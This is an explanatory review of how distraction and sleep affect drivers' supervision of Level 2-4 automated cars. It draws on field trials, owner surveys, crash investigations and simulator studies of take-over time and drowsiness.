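# Driver distraction and sleep in automated driving, and how reclining seats and rest-oriented cabins affect supervision

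## What the person in the driver's seat is still needed for

Driving automation is technology that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle for part or all of a trip. The usual scale for describing it, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Nearly all privately owned automated cars fall in the lower half of that scale and still need a person in the driver's seat. People in that seat look at their phones, grow drowsy and sometimes fall asleep. A seat that reclines far enough to rest in makes sleep easier and moves the driver's hands, feet and eyes away from where they have to be to resume driving.

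The harm from distraction or sleep depends on what the person in the driver's seat still has to do. At Level 2, they must notice problems, and at Level 3, they must respond to requests to take over. At Level 4, they have no driving role within the system's limits.

### Three roles

In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road at all times. The driver is responsible for everything else, including detecting hazards and failures in the automation, according to the definition in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Supervision means watching the road and the system closely enough to notice a failure and correct it without being prompted. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes supervising more comfortable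 but doesn't reduce the driver's responsibilities.

Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives and monitors the road within set limits. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), Liu Fawang, an official at China's industry ministry, explained that the driver does not have to monitor the road continuously but must respond when the system requests it. The article also uses the industry's slogan for this, "eyes-off, mind-on", but a driver absorbed in a film seems unlikely to keep their mind on the road.

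A car with high automation (Level 4), such as a robotaxi, drives itself within set limits and brings itself to safety there without human help. *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level* (Albergotti, 2025) explains that robotaxis fall short of Level 5 because they cannot leave the areas their operators have mapped and because staff can step in remotely when the onboard computers cannot handle a situation. A human may therefore still help such a car, but not from the driver's seat.

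The limits in these definitions are the operating conditions (roads, speeds, weather and traffic) for which the maker designed the system. A level therefore describes a feature in use rather than a whole car. A driver can be free to read in a slow daytime queue and have to supervise constantly a few minutes later.

### A stopped car in the lane ahead

A car with its automation on is following another vehicle on a motorway at night at 110 km/h, about 31 metres per second. The vehicle in front swerves out of the lane, revealing a broken-down car 200 metres ahead. At a steady speed, the automated car would reach it in 6.5 seconds. Stopping with hard braking on a dry road, at say 7 metres per second squared, takes about 67 metres, so the driver or the car has to start braking within 4.4 seconds to avoid hitting it.

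At Level 2, the driver is responsible for responding within those 4.4 seconds. A driver who spends the first two finishing a text message has 2.4 left to see the car ahead, realize it is not moving and brake. The automation may brake or a collision warning may sound, but the driver cannot count on either. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles with no recorded braking or steering by car or driver. The NTSB judged that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stopped vehicle when traveling at highway speed in the dark.

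At Level 3, the system has to detect the broken-down car and brake for it in the same 4.4 seconds while the driver reads, provided the road and speed are within its operating conditions. The driver is needed when the system meets something it cannot handle. Suppose its sensors detect the stopped car from 300 metres away, with wreckage and people across the neighbouring lanes, and the system was not designed for this situation. The car then issues a take-over request, a signal for the driver to resume driving, usually with some mix of sound, light and vibration.

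The time budget is the time between that request and the moment when the driver must be in control. If the driver must be in control in time to brake for the wreck, the budget here is 7.6 seconds at a steady speed. Some researchers count to the collision instead, which gives 9.8 seconds, so comparing published budgets requires checking where each one ends. The car can also lengthen the budget by slowing down as it issues the request.

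Take-over time is the time a driver needs, after the request, to steer, brake or switch the automation off. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers use the term loosely. Some measure it until the driver's hands return to the wheel. The review defines it as ending at the first deliberate input, typically more than 2 degrees of steering or more than 10 per cent of brake pedal travel, because returning the hands to the wheel is largely reflex and varies little between situations.

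Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver at the average would have nearly five of the 7.6 seconds left over. A driver who needed 19.79 seconds would, at a steady speed, have covered 600 metres, twice the distance available. The distribution also has a long tail of slow responders, so a time budget that suits the average driver is too short for some. A quick response may still be a bad one, so researchers separately measure take-over quality, which is how well the driver drives just after taking over, judged by braking, lane keeping, distance to hazards and errors.

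If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means it brings itself to a safer state, usually a stop. General Motors (GM) has described one for the system it plans to sell in 2028. If the driver ignores the alerts, the car will look for a safe place to stop (Jacobs, *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2025). Not every road has one, and a car that stops in a live lane, even if it has avoided a wreck, is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

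When a Level 4 system encounters a broken-down car, it brakes, steers around it, or stops and waits, without sending any request that anyone's safety depends on. The person in the driver's seat therefore has no deadline for taking over, and may notice the car only when the brakes jolt, or not at all.

### What distraction and sleep do in each role

At Level 2, the harm starts as soon as the driver stops paying attention, because the driver is the only dependable check on the automation. A driver who is looking elsewhere gets no warning that this check is missing. Distraction and sleep both remove it and differ mainly in how long they do so, since a distracted driver may look up again in a second or two and a sleeping one will not. On most trips nothing happens during the lapse, and the driver arrives with no sign that anything went wrong.

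Level 3 automation allows the driver to be distracted, although distraction delays the response to a take-over request. The driver has to put the phone down, look up, work out what is going on and act, all within the time budget. Level 3 does not allow for sleep, because a sleeping driver may miss the request altogether, or may wake and steer promptly while still in sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor performance that follow waking. A test that measured only take-over time would not detect this impairment.

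Chinese rules for Level 3 pilot cars let drivers look away briefly but forbid them to close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* (2026). If the car detects any of these violations, it issues a take-over request, which the driver must answer at once. This is an awkward remedy for sleep, because a sleeping driver is especially likely to miss the request or answer it badly.

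At Level 4, a sleeping occupant does no harm as long as the trip begins and ends inside the operating conditions. A car that drives itself only on the motorway needs a driver at the exit. This hand-over is easier than one at a wreck, because the exit is on the car's map and the car can start waking the occupant minutes ahead. To count as Level 4 for that trip, the car must be able to park itself somewhere sensible if the occupant stays asleep.

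### Which systems put people in which role

In early December 2026 the main systems sort as follows.

| What the person must do | In use | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch the road throughout (Level 2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise | Second-generation BlueCruise, Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro and a BMW system, all for 2027 |
| Take over when asked (Level 3) | One BAIC and one Changan model, in Chinese pilot schemes | GM and Ford "eyes-off" systems for 2028; a Mercedes successor to Drive Pilot, no date |
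| Nothing, inside the service area (Level 4) | Waymo and Tesla robotaxis | Privately owned Tesla Cybercab, first sales due this month |

Most of the commercial effort is going into Level 2. In *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* (2026), Levin describes a race to match Tesla with systems that will handle city streets as well as motorways while the driver supervises. Ford is building the Fathom, a pickup that will start at $28,350. According to Lichtenberg, in *‘The price is really the point’* (2026), it will drive itself from on-ramp to off-ramp, including merges, interchanges and lane changes. Perez points out in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving* (2026) that it is still a Level 2 system and the driver is responsible throughout. Carmakers now call the more capable systems "Level 2++", but the added capability does not reduce the driver's duty to watch.

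Level 3 has lost ground in Europe and the United States. Mercedes was first, selling Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the system at first worked only up to 60 km/h in dense German traffic, and later up to 95 km/h. In the US, it worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on approved motorways in daylight and good weather. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* (2026) reports that American owners paid $2,500 a year for it. Mercedes left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS this year, citing weak demand and high production costs. The old hardware also lacked the computing power for even 100 km/h, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* (2026).

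Reports conflict on whether Mercedes has given up on Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* (2026) reported in November that the company plans to skip it and go to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz disagrees and has better evidence. Mercedes said early this year that it was developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, its head of driver assistance said in June that it was not abandoning Level 3, and its technology chief described such a system in October as a step for the coming years. None of them gave a date. In March, electrive's *GM startet Level-3-Straßentests für den Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) noted that BMW has also pulled back from Level 3.

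China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for public roads. BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S may drive itself in a single lane at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing, and Changan's car may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing. A Changan manager said in February 2026, in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*, that only the pilot operators could run the cars, but the public could book rides. Higher speeds are still at the testing stage, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), dated 3 December. China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* (2026), it will require manufacturers to explain the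 driver's role in the manual, on their websites and on the car's screens.

The American "eyes-off" systems are still plans. GM intends to start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, on highways, and said in March 2026 that safety in this mode will not depend on "continuous driver vigilance". In AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026), a GM executive said drivers might look at a phone or laptop, take a meeting or watch a film. He did not mention sleep, and a system that calls the driver back at exit ramps could hardly allow it without a long warning. Ford is also aiming for 2028, with a Level 3 system that will use lidar, a laser-based sensor, and cost extra, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Ford confirmed the date on 3 December but declined to say more, VietnamPlus' *Ford ra mắt hệ thống lái rảnh tay thế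 hệ mới* reported. Some car executives see safety and liability problems in any system that repeatedly hands control back to the driver, according to IT之家's *通用汽车：目标让旗下最畅销皮卡和 SUV 实现“脱眼”自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Waymo runs Level 4 commercial robotaxis in 11 US cities, according to Mint's *Tesla's $29,990 Cybercab orders open for select buyers* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab would make private owners passengers too. It has no steering wheel or pedals and works only inside Tesla's robotaxi service areas (*Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US*, 2026), so its owner can sleep without affecting the driving. Elon Musk expects to sell "a few" in December, but the software that owners need was still unfinished on 3 December, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* (2026).

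The role of the person in the driver's seat could be harder to judge in Teslas with a steering wheel. Owners of these cars have only supervised self-driving today, but Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026) reports that Tesla hopes to switch on unsupervised driving in some customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. If it works only in certain areas, the person in the driver's seat will still have to supervise the car everywhere else.

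Someone deciding what a driver may do in a given car has to answer these questions in order. Which role does the person have on each part of the trip? If the role is to supervise, what keeps the person watching? If it is to respond to a takeover request, how much time does the car give, and can a slow driver, in whatever posture and state the cabin permits, take over well within that time? What does the car do when nobody responds, and can it do that everywhere on the route? What evidence supports each answer?

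## How far attention drifts when the car drives

A Level 2 driver has to watch a system that works on almost every trip, and people are bad at monitoring systems that rarely fail. Psychologists found this in radar operators, plant controllers and pilots long before cars could steer themselves. They proposed several causes, which lead to different predictions about when a driver's attention will fail.

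### Why watching is hard

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British airmen searching for submarines on radar missed more echoes as a watch went on. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and they did no better for the rest of the two-hour watch.

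If this decline, called the vigilance decrement, also occurs in cars, a driver will get worse at noticing problems over tens of minutes in a single drive, even if rested, willing to pay attention and without a phone in reach. The driver's eyes may stay on the road, so a camera could miss the decline. It should ease after a break and should not depend on how long the driver has owned the car. The effect may be smaller in a car because more happens on a road than on Mackworth's clock.

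Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but then leave people the parts they could not automate and ask them to check the automation. Operators who no longer do the work lose their skill and their sense of what the process is doing. They have to recover both after something has gone wrong, when the work is hardest. In a car, better automation should therefore leave the driver with rarer, harder emergencies and less practice for them. A driver who still does some of the steering should cope better than one who only watches.

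Trust also grows with experience. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do simulated flight tasks while automation checked the engine gauges for faults. People whose automation was consistently reliable caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When the gauges were the only task, people caught the failures well with either kind of automation. Trust seems to have led people to shift their attention to something else worth doing, which in a car is often using a phone.

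If the same thing happens on the road, distraction should rise over weeks of uneventful trips and fall again after a fright. The danger is overreliance, where drivers trust the automation with more than it can do and fail to supervise it. This can happen even when their eyes are on the road. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) cites earlier research in which drivers saw a hazard developing and did not intervene because they believed the car would handle it.

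A driver's own experience is weak evidence for that kind of trust. Someone who commutes both ways five days a week makes about 300 trips in seven months. If none of those trips involves a dangerous failure, the driver can be 95 per cent confident only that such failures occur on fewer than about 1 trip in 100. At that rate, the driver would experience one every ten weeks on average.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

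On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and intervene. The NTSB found that the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

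The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and did little to check what its operators were doing. One crash cannot show how often paid operators look away, but it does show that a wage and an explicit duty to watch do not guarantee attention. Private owners are not paid to watch the road and have no supervisor.

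### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The best-known measurements of drift over time come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the original study, their researchers lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for about a month and filmed them driving. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering and requires hands on the wheel.

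IIHS found that drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, and more than 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. These figures come from the correction now at the top of *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The figures IIHS first announced, more than twice and more than 12 times, are wrong but still circulate. IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo footage, recoded it and dropped the Evoque data. The corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), covers only the ten Volvo drivers. Those drivers were no more disengaged with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually, which suggests that automating the steering is what increases disengagement.

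Driving with both hands off the wheel was less common than the multiples suggest. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers along with 19 new ones. With Pilot Assist on, the original ten had both hands off the wheel 0.5 per cent of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2 per cent in the last two. The 2024 paper also reports a 17-fold difference in the odds, but here the comparison is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the drivers' own first two weeks, the odds rose 9.6-fold. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the plausible range for the 17-fold figure is about 3 to 88.

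Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so the drivers fall into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that each group spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or other object, or operating the car's controls by hand.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist driving, weeks 3–4 |
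| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction then more than tripled, as we would expect if their trust in it grew. The vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring, is a poor explanation because the average trip included only 13 minutes of motorway driving. However, the evidence for the increase is limited to about 36 minutes of driving by ten people in group B and an hour of driving in group A.

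Group C produced far more data and showed a different pattern. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, so weeks of uneventful driving cannot have been the cause. They used different software from the earlier groups, and the researchers had also recruited them for higher motorway mileage. Their training emphasized the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Any of these differences could have affected how distracted they were, and nine people are too few to separate the effects.

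Coders recorded what drivers did with their hands, so a driver counted as distracted may still have been watching the road. In group C, the most common entry across all driving modes was simply holding a phone. Typing or swiping on one took up less than 1 per cent of the group's time with Pilot Assist. The total also includes presses of steering-wheel buttons, some of which presumably adjusted Pilot Assist itself. Even so, the group's average episode lasted 18 or 19 seconds with Pilot Assist on, compared with 10 to 13 in manual driving. At 110 km/h, the car covers more than half a kilometre in 18 seconds. The 4.4 seconds a driver has to start braking for the broken-down car could all pass within one such episode.

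### What owners believe

Mueller and colleagues, also at IIHS, asked 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems in 2021 whether they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road themselves. Fifty-three per cent of GM Super Cruise users said yes, as did 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Most of those who said yes had free-flowing motorway traffic in mind. None of the three systems was designed to be used without the driver watching the road.

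What they said about their habits follows the same order.

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, system on | 54% | 44% | 22% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, system off | 12% | 19% | 10% |
| Think looking away that long is safe, system on | 76% | 36% | 27% |
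| Have had to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 48% | 23% |

The bottom row suggests that trust depends on more than how long drivers go without an unpleasant surprise. Super Cruise and ProPILOT users had such surprises about equally often, yet Super Cruise users trusted their system the most and ProPILOT users the least. Autopilot users had twice as many surprises as ProPILOT users and were still far more willing to stop watching. The design of the systems or the people who buy them must also play a part. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may suggest to them that the car needs less watching than it does. Its owners were also older than Tesla owners and more often men than Nissan owners, and Mueller and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effect of the system from differences between its buyers.

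Shared steering could also explain the lower distraction among ProPILOT users. Nissan's system keeps working while the driver steers within the lane, whereas Autopilot and Super Cruise stop steering when the driver steers. Bainbridge's argument favours shared steering, because the driver stays in practice and has a reason to keep hold of the wheel.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a better test of this idea, an online survey of 1,260 owners that added Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise is hands-free like Super Cruise but shares steering like ProPILOT, so the comparison is not simply between hands-free and hands-on systems. Owners watched videos of a drive past a pickup truck towing a trailer. Those with shared steering were 40 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when the trailer ran close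 to their lane, and 48 per cent less likely when it weaved. The two groups gave similar answers for an empty road.

The owners answered questions about video clips, and nobody filmed them driving. BlueCruise was also in use during the two fatal Ford crashes of 2024. Shared steering may well help, but it does not replace checking that the driver is looking at the road.

### Evidence that drivers stay engaged

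The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah recruited 30 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. Each drove a test route with and without it, commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test.

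On the test drives, a small device buzzed against the driver's skin at intervals, and the driver pressed a button in response. A slow or missed press means driving is taking up more of the driver's mental capacity. Drivers responded less well with the automation on, and the researchers thought this may have been because drivers were paying more attention to the road than in manual driving. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same pattern. After the weeks of commuting, attention with the automation on had fallen, at least on the simpler motorway.

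A slow response shows that a driver is busy, but the driver might be absorbed in a conversation or trying to work out what an unfamiliar car is about to do. These were also supervised test drives, on which few people would pick up a phone. The result counts against the idea that automation lulls new users at once, but it is weaker evidence about what experienced owners do when alone.

The commuting weeks are more informative because the researchers added a control that the Volvo studies lacked. Once a week, on a random day, they told drivers to leave the automation off. Drivers did more non-driving activities with automation on than during stretches when they had chosen to drive manually, but not more than on the days when they had to drive manually. The same was true of visible signs of tiredness.

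The most likely explanation is that drivers switch automation on in easy traffic, where they would have reached for a phone anyway, and drive manually when conditions get difficult. Drivers in the study did use automation less in bad weather, heavy traffic and roadworks. They also handled their phones more with each week in the car, whether the automation was on or off.

This weakens the Volvo findings. Reagan and colleagues let the volunteers choose when to use Pilot Assist and when to drive manually, so part of the gap between 15 and 32 per cent in group C may come from the traffic in which they used it. Distraction during manual driving also rose over the month in groups A and C, much as it did in Utah. In group B it fell while distraction with Pilot Assist rose, but that group has only 36 minutes of data.

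Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from measuring different things. The buzzer measures mental effort, the Volvo footage shows what drivers do with their hands, and the surveys record what owners believe. The studies mostly agree that new users, except those in group C, tend to be careful at first and then relax. In Utah, the cars issued more warnings for slack steering or looking away from the road as the weeks passed.

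Researchers still disagree about whether automation causes the distraction or only accompanies it, and the answer affects whether Level 2 makes driving safer overall. If drivers would use their phones anyway, a car that holds its lane and its distance should make that less dangerous. Reagan and colleagues accept this logic but say that nobody has demonstrated the benefit. The cause matters less for deciding what a driver may do at Level 2, because either way, a person whose job is to notice a stopped car spends a good part of an easy motorway drive doing something else.

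### Newer systems

The Volvo footage dates from 2016 to 2019 and the owner survey from 2021, and the Utah cars were 2017 to 2019 models. Many newer cars steer more smoothly and use a camera to check the driver's eyes. Smoother steering could increase the drift in attention, though the camera could reduce it.

Direct measurements of where drivers look are scarce for these cars. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) includes eye-tracking data from ordinary driving between February 2022 and February 2023. Drivers' glances into the car were shorter at higher speeds and longer when lane centring was on. An older study of Tesla drivers, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, also found longer off-road glances with Autopilot on. The 2025 paper reproduced the pattern with a simulated driver that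 divides its attention between road and screen as well as it can. On that account, longer glances are a sensible response to a car that holds its lane and can occur without tiredness or misplaced trust. They become dangerous when the car does not brake for a stopped vehicle.

In *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025), 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles over 14 months with a Level 2 system that monitored them by camera, and they were highly responsive to its reminders. But drivers who respond quickly to reminders can still drift often. MIT researcher Pnina Gershon warns of "check behaviors", brief glances at the road that pass a camera's check without restoring attention, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers in an earlier Tesla study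 learned to do much the same by nudging the steering wheel.

The same doubt applies to the largest data set. Tesla's *Article 39*, its case for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covers 513 million lane changes in North America. The driver-monitoring system issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of them. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness, but the figure leaves out every lapse too short or too subtle to trigger a warning. It also covers only the moments before a lane change and has no equivalent for manual driving.

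Crash rates might show whether drifting attention does any harm, but this evidence is also mixed. Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system on than in its manually driven cars with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather or time of day, and the Utah control days show how much drivers' choice of when to use automation can distort such comparisons. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS says the data on adaptive cruise control and lane centring show no safety benefit and more distraction. She is describing driver assistance in general, most of which is much simpler than Tesla's system, so she and Tesla could both be right about the cars they describe.

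The newest road data show drivers supervising the car. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking control from Level 2 systems. Excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes left 6,206 takeovers. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases. Many of them had evidently seen something that concerned them and acted on it. However, the clips include only drivers who took over, so they cannot show how many hazards went unnoticed.

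## How soon and how often drivers fall asleep

Drivers who stop paying attention may also fall asleep. In one experiment, some fell asleep within an hour of handing control to the car. Preventing this depends on whether the driver meant to sleep and whether the system allows sleeping.

### Dozing off, sleeping on purpose and sleeping with permission

Some drivers doze off while they are supposed to be supervising. Fedore (2026), in *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, describes Eric Secrist, a Tesla owner in Wyoming who has accidentally nodded off while the car did much of the driving. Drivers like him want to stay awake, so breaks, shorter stretches of automation and early drowsiness warnings can help. Fines are less useful, except perhaps to discourage people from setting out tired.

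Other drivers sleep on purpose in cars that require them to watch the road. A Californian who admitted doing this with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) explained that the system had improved, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), a Russian summary of an NBC News investigation. These drivers already know they are sleepy, so a drowsiness warning gives them no new information. A monitor they cannot fool, a penalty, or losing the use of the system might stop them.

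At Level 4, the system permits sleep within its operating conditions, so the designer has to plan for waking the occupant instead of keeping them awake.

Witness accounts and dashboard camera footage rarely show whether a driver dozed off by accident or napped on purpose, so in most cases on public roads it is unclear which remedy would have worked.

### Monotony and lack of sleep

People get sleepier the longer they have been awake. The body clock also makes them sleepier in the hours after midnight and, to a lesser extent, in the early afternoon. Caffeine can mask a lack of sleep for a while, but only sleep cures it. IIHS says that loud music and cold air do little for a drowsy driver, but a short nap can help.

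Well-rested people also lose alertness when they have too little to do, which researchers call passive fatigue. It can build up within minutes and often lifts when the person gets something to do. An empty motorway is already monotonous to drive, and automation takes away most of the remaining work. *Drowsiness in conditional automation* (Goncalves, Happee and Bengler, 2016) cites earlier research by Neubauer and colleagues in which drivers became less engaged after using automation and then responded more slowly to a critical event than drivers who had not used it.

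Passive fatigue and lack of sleep add up. Steering can help a driver stay awake after a short night, and a car that steers itself removes that help. Limiting the length of automated stretches would reduce passive fatigue, but a driver who has slept only five hours still needs to stop and sleep.

Drowsiness turns into sleep gradually. Sleep researchers use brain activity to tell light sleep (N1) from stable sleep (N2) and deep sleep (N3). At first a driver may drop into N1 for only a few seconds at a time, and people roused from N1 often insist they were awake. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in a three-second lapse.

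### Measuring sleepiness

Driving researchers usually measure sleepiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate how sleepy they have felt over the last few minutes. It runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). At 7 the person is sleepy but can stay awake without effort, and at 8 staying awake takes some effort. The European Union based its rules for drowsiness warnings on this scale.

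Such ratings are cheap and need no equipment, but asking for one can rouse a drowsy person, and people may misjudge their own state. The two experiments below used other scales, whose scores do not convert exactly to Karolinska scores.

### How quickly drowsiness builds

*Tiredness and level 3*, published in 2017 by UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurers' association, describes the more informative of the two studies. Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig put 60 people in a driving simulator. Half had slept normally and drove in the morning or afternoon. The other half had agreed to sleep no more than five hours and avoid caffeine, and drove between 8 p.m. and midnight. In each group, 15 people drove manually and 15 used a Level 3 system that would prompt them to take over when necessary. None had a phone or anything else to occupy them.

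Trained observers watched each driver's face and upper body on camera for one minute in every five. They counted signs such as yawns and long blinks, and scored tiredness from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired). They rated drivers as moderately tired if their eyes closed for half a second to a second at a time, or if they stared without blinking for more than three seconds.

| Group (15 drivers each) | Average sleep the night before | Time until half were moderately tired |
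| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated, short sleep | 4 h 52 min | About 20 minutes |
| Automated, normal sleep | 7 h 52 min | About 35 minutes |
| Manual, short sleep | 4 h 52 min | About 40 minutes |
| Manual, normal sleep | 7 h 52 min | Not reached in about an hour |

Automation made drivers tired about as quickly as losing three hours' sleep did. Some drivers in the automated groups closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. These drivers had probably slept normally, because the researchers ended the drive early for sleep-deprived drivers who became moderately tired. The researchers didn't tell drivers about this rule, so that nobody would pretend to be tired to finish early.

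The comparison between automated and manual driving is fair, since both groups in each pair drove at the same time of day. The effect of short sleep is harder to isolate, because the short sleepers also drove late in the evening and through a simulated night. The scoring may have made manual drivers look slightly more alert, because observers counted holding the wheel with both hands as a sign of alertness, and people in an automated car have no reason to do that. This could explain a one-point difference near the alert end of the scale, but not long eye closures.

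Ninety per cent of the tired drivers switched the automation off within 6 to 7 seconds of the take-over request, and they then handled a braking car ahead about as well as the manual drivers. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than the manual drivers. UDV therefore recommended giving tired drivers 12 to 15 seconds of warning. The recommendation does not cover sleeping drivers, who take longer and may perform badly after waking.

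UDV also concluded that a Level 3 drive with nothing else to do should last no more than 15 minutes. This limit is strict, given that half of the rested drivers took more than half an hour to become even moderately tired. The limit also fits Level 2 better than Level 3. A Level 3 driver may watch a film, and UDV suggests that an activity controlled by the car could help keep drivers awake. Goncalves and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Miller and colleagues, in which people yawned or closed their eyes for long periods more often when supervising than when using other media. A driver in a hands-free Level 2 car doesn't have this option, because anything absorbing enough to keep them awake would also take their attention off the road.

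The Delft study by Goncalves and colleagues, run in a simulator in Munich, was closer to the Level 2 task. Although its title refers to conditional automation, participants had to watch the road at all times with their hands in their laps. The researchers excluded anyone who reported sleeping badly in the previous two days. The 15 people in the drowsy group came between 2 and 4 p.m., after lunch and without coffee, and the researchers took away their watches. The simulated motorway was endless and straight, with no traffic or trees.

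Participants rated their drowsiness on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale, pressing a number whenever they felt a change. Most reached level 5, where a person feels foggy and is losing interest in staying awake, in under 15 minutes. The average was 13.3 minutes (the paper prints "s" for seconds, evidently a mistake), but times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

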